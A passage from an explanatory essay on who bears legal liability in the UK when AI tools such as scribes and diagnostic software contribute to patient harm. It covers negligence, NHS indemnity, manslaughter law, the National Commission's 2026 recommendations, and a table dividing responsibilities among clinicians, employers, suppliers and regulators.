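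The patient must prove carelessness and also show that reasonable care would probably have spared him some harm. Clyde & Co expects the second point to be difficult to prove if nobody can reproduce the output the AI would have produced when used properly. A language model might produce a different answer when lawyers enter the same question two years later, which is another good reason to keep the original output.

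A clinician who reasonably relied on an AI tool was not negligent, even if its output was wrong. That is fair to the clinician, but the patient may have to sue someone else.

### Why claims land on the clinician's side

A patient knows who treated him, and his doctor already owes him a legal duty of care. He can't sue the AI, which has no legal personality, and he has no contract with the company that made it.

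The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim against the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness, but Parliament wrote it with physical goods in mind. Clyde & Co thinks that radiology equipment with built-in AI might count as a product while a chatbot might not. The Law Commission is reviewing the definition of a product and planned to consult the public later in 2026. Claims under the Act expire ten years after the maker supplied the product, so people could lose the right to claim if an AI tool contributes to harm that takes years to appear.

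So patients will mostly claim against whoever treated them, but in the NHS a nurse or hospital doctor seldom pays. An employer is liable for its staff's negligence at work, which is called vicarious liability. A hospital also has a duty to its patients that it can't delegate. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of a trust that buys a diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. The trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect in the tool. It can try to recover some of the money from the developer under its contract or, as the law firm Mills & Reeve notes, under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

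GP partners are more exposed to legal claims than hospital staff because they run the practice that a patient would sue. NHS England has warned that practices "may still be liable" for negligence claims arising from AI scribes, according to Pulse's *GP liability warning as health secretary pushes use of AI in NHS*.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, published its first detailed advice on AI, *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, in September 2026. The guidance confirms that NHS Resolution's indemnity schemes cover care that involves AI, on their usual terms. NHS Resolution also considers patients far more likely to bring claims against the NHS body that treated them than against a developer.

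Indemnity cover applies even if an employee used a tool her organisation had not approved, as long as she was treating NHS patients as part of her job. A nurse who gave the wrong dose after secretly asking a chatbot would not have to pay the patient's compensation herself, though her employer could discipline her. Employers should tell staff this, because it removes one reason to hide such a mistake.

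The indemnity covers claims by patients. It does not protect a doctor's registration, and many doctors pay a defence organisation such as the Medical Protection Society to represent them before the GMC. NHS Resolution also will not pay to defend someone against criminal charges of gross negligence if they wilfully departed from their employer's processes.

NHS Resolution advises clinicians to always check an AI result before making a clinical decision, and to record any reasons for following or overriding it. Asking for reasons either way avoids the flaw in the New Zealand guidance. But following this advice literally would be far too much work for a GP who signs 30 scribe notes a day. It makes more sense for decisions that could change the patient's treatment, such as whether to act on a risk score.

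It recommends that organisations log which tools and versions were in use and when, and set thresholds for spotting "drift", a change in a model's performance over time. Contracts should require the manufacturer to hold enough indemnity cover and give the NHS body a clear way to recover its costs. A trust that agrees to carry the risk, a decision in which ward doctors have no say, may have to pay for a software fault.

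### When carelessness becomes a crime

If a patient dies, the most serious charge a clinician is likely to face is gross negligence manslaughter. Prosecutors must prove that she breached her duty of care, that a reasonable person would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death, and that the breach caused the death. The jury must also consider her conduct so exceptionally bad that it amounts to a crime. Signing an AI-generated note after reading it hastily would almost never meet that test.

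The Court of Appeal set a further limit in 2017, when it quashed the manslaughter conviction of Honey Rose, an optometrist. She had failed to properly examine the back of a boy's eyes, where images showed signs of the condition that later killed him. The court held that the risk of death must be obvious from what the professional knew at the time, not from what she would have learned by doing her job properly. On that reasoning, prosecutors would struggle to convict a doctor of manslaughter for never opening an AI alert, unless she already knew that the patient was in danger. The patient's family could still sue, and her regulator could still act.

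The officials who handled the invented football match also faced questions about their jobs rather than about a crime. Misconduct in public office, the traditional offence for public servants, requires wilful wrongdoing or wilful neglect, so it does not cover an honest failure to check a fixture list.

### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up the National Commission in September 2025 to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that 761 people and organisations answered the commission's call for evidence, and that between 77 and 88 per cent of each group of respondents thought the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. People who are content with the law have less reason to respond, so the public as a whole may be less worried. Patient Safety Learning reported that respondents largely agreed that accountability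 should not rest with one person or institution, although health professionals also wanted to keep clinical accountability.

The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the summary in techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, one of the Commission's principles is that nobody should be left responsible for something they can't understand, control or act on. Under that principle, the clinician with 20 cases in each group clearly isn't responsible for detecting the gap, because she can't detect it, while the hospital and the supplier can.

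The principle gives less guidance on who should be responsible instead. techUK represents technology companies, and a supplier could use the same words to argue that it has no control over how a busy hospital uses its product. The hospital could reply that it doesn't understand the supplier's model. Patients need somebody to answer for the harm during that dispute, and the hospital's non-delegable duty to them mostly ensures that somebody does.

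The Commission also recommends that contracts state in advance which risk controls the manufacturer and the healthcare provider will each supply, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It proposes a national toolbox to help organisations judge whether they are ready for a particular AI product. Organisations would share their own methods in return for access to what others had learned.

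The Commission wants tools to be monitored continuously after they go into use, rather than relying on a single approval. It also wants regular performance reports, and fines for manufacturers that break the law. New models could start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation later, as learner drivers do. The Commission also wants health equity to be central to safety and performance, which could help with bias, provided somebody collects enough cases from each group.

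Product liability is the main gap. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", blamed for harm regardless of who caused it. But she was disappointed that it had made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. Her criticism seems right, because a better contract sets how a trust and its supplier share the cost but doesn't give the patient a claim against the supplier.

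The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). A working group will clarify who is responsible for what, and the health department will work with the Patient Safety Commissioner on redress for patients. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists NHS Resolution, the Care Quality Commission and the professional regulators among the group's members.

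Acceptance has not changed any law yet. The MHRA has promised a detailed plan and a consultation on which software counts as a medical device, both by spring 2027. The consultation will propose looking at a product's functions, design and context as well as its stated purpose. That change could bring some scribes back under the device rules, which would restore their makers' duty to investigate incidents. The working group has to keep to its members' existing legal powers, so it can explain the present division of responsibility more easily than change it.

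### What each party can reasonably do

If people are responsible for what they can see and change, the work divides roughly as follows. The health service has the most developed arrangements, but a council or government department could divide the work in much the same way.

| Party | What it can see or change | What it can reasonably be asked to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional | The case in front of her | Check important facts, correct errors, report what she saw, and say when she had no time to check |
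| Manager or clinical lead | Workload and local use of the tool | Allow time for checking, answer reports, and suspend the tool if necessary |
| Employer | Results across all its cases | Test the tool and its human check before relying on them, compare groups, keep records of versions, and keep staff in practice |
| Supplier | Design, training data and updates | Disclose known weaknesses, warn users of changes, fix repeated faults, and accept its share of the cost in the contract |
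| Regulators and government | Reports from every user | Pool those reports, say what a minimum check involves, and close the gap in product liability |

A failure by one party changes what we can ask of the next. If a hospital allows a doctor 20 seconds to check each note, she can't guarantee that every line is true. She can still refuse to sign anything she knows is false, and tell her manager in writing that she is not reading the notes in full. If the hospital then keeps the same schedule, it has decided to run the scribe without a working check, and it should answer for the errors a proper reading would have caught.
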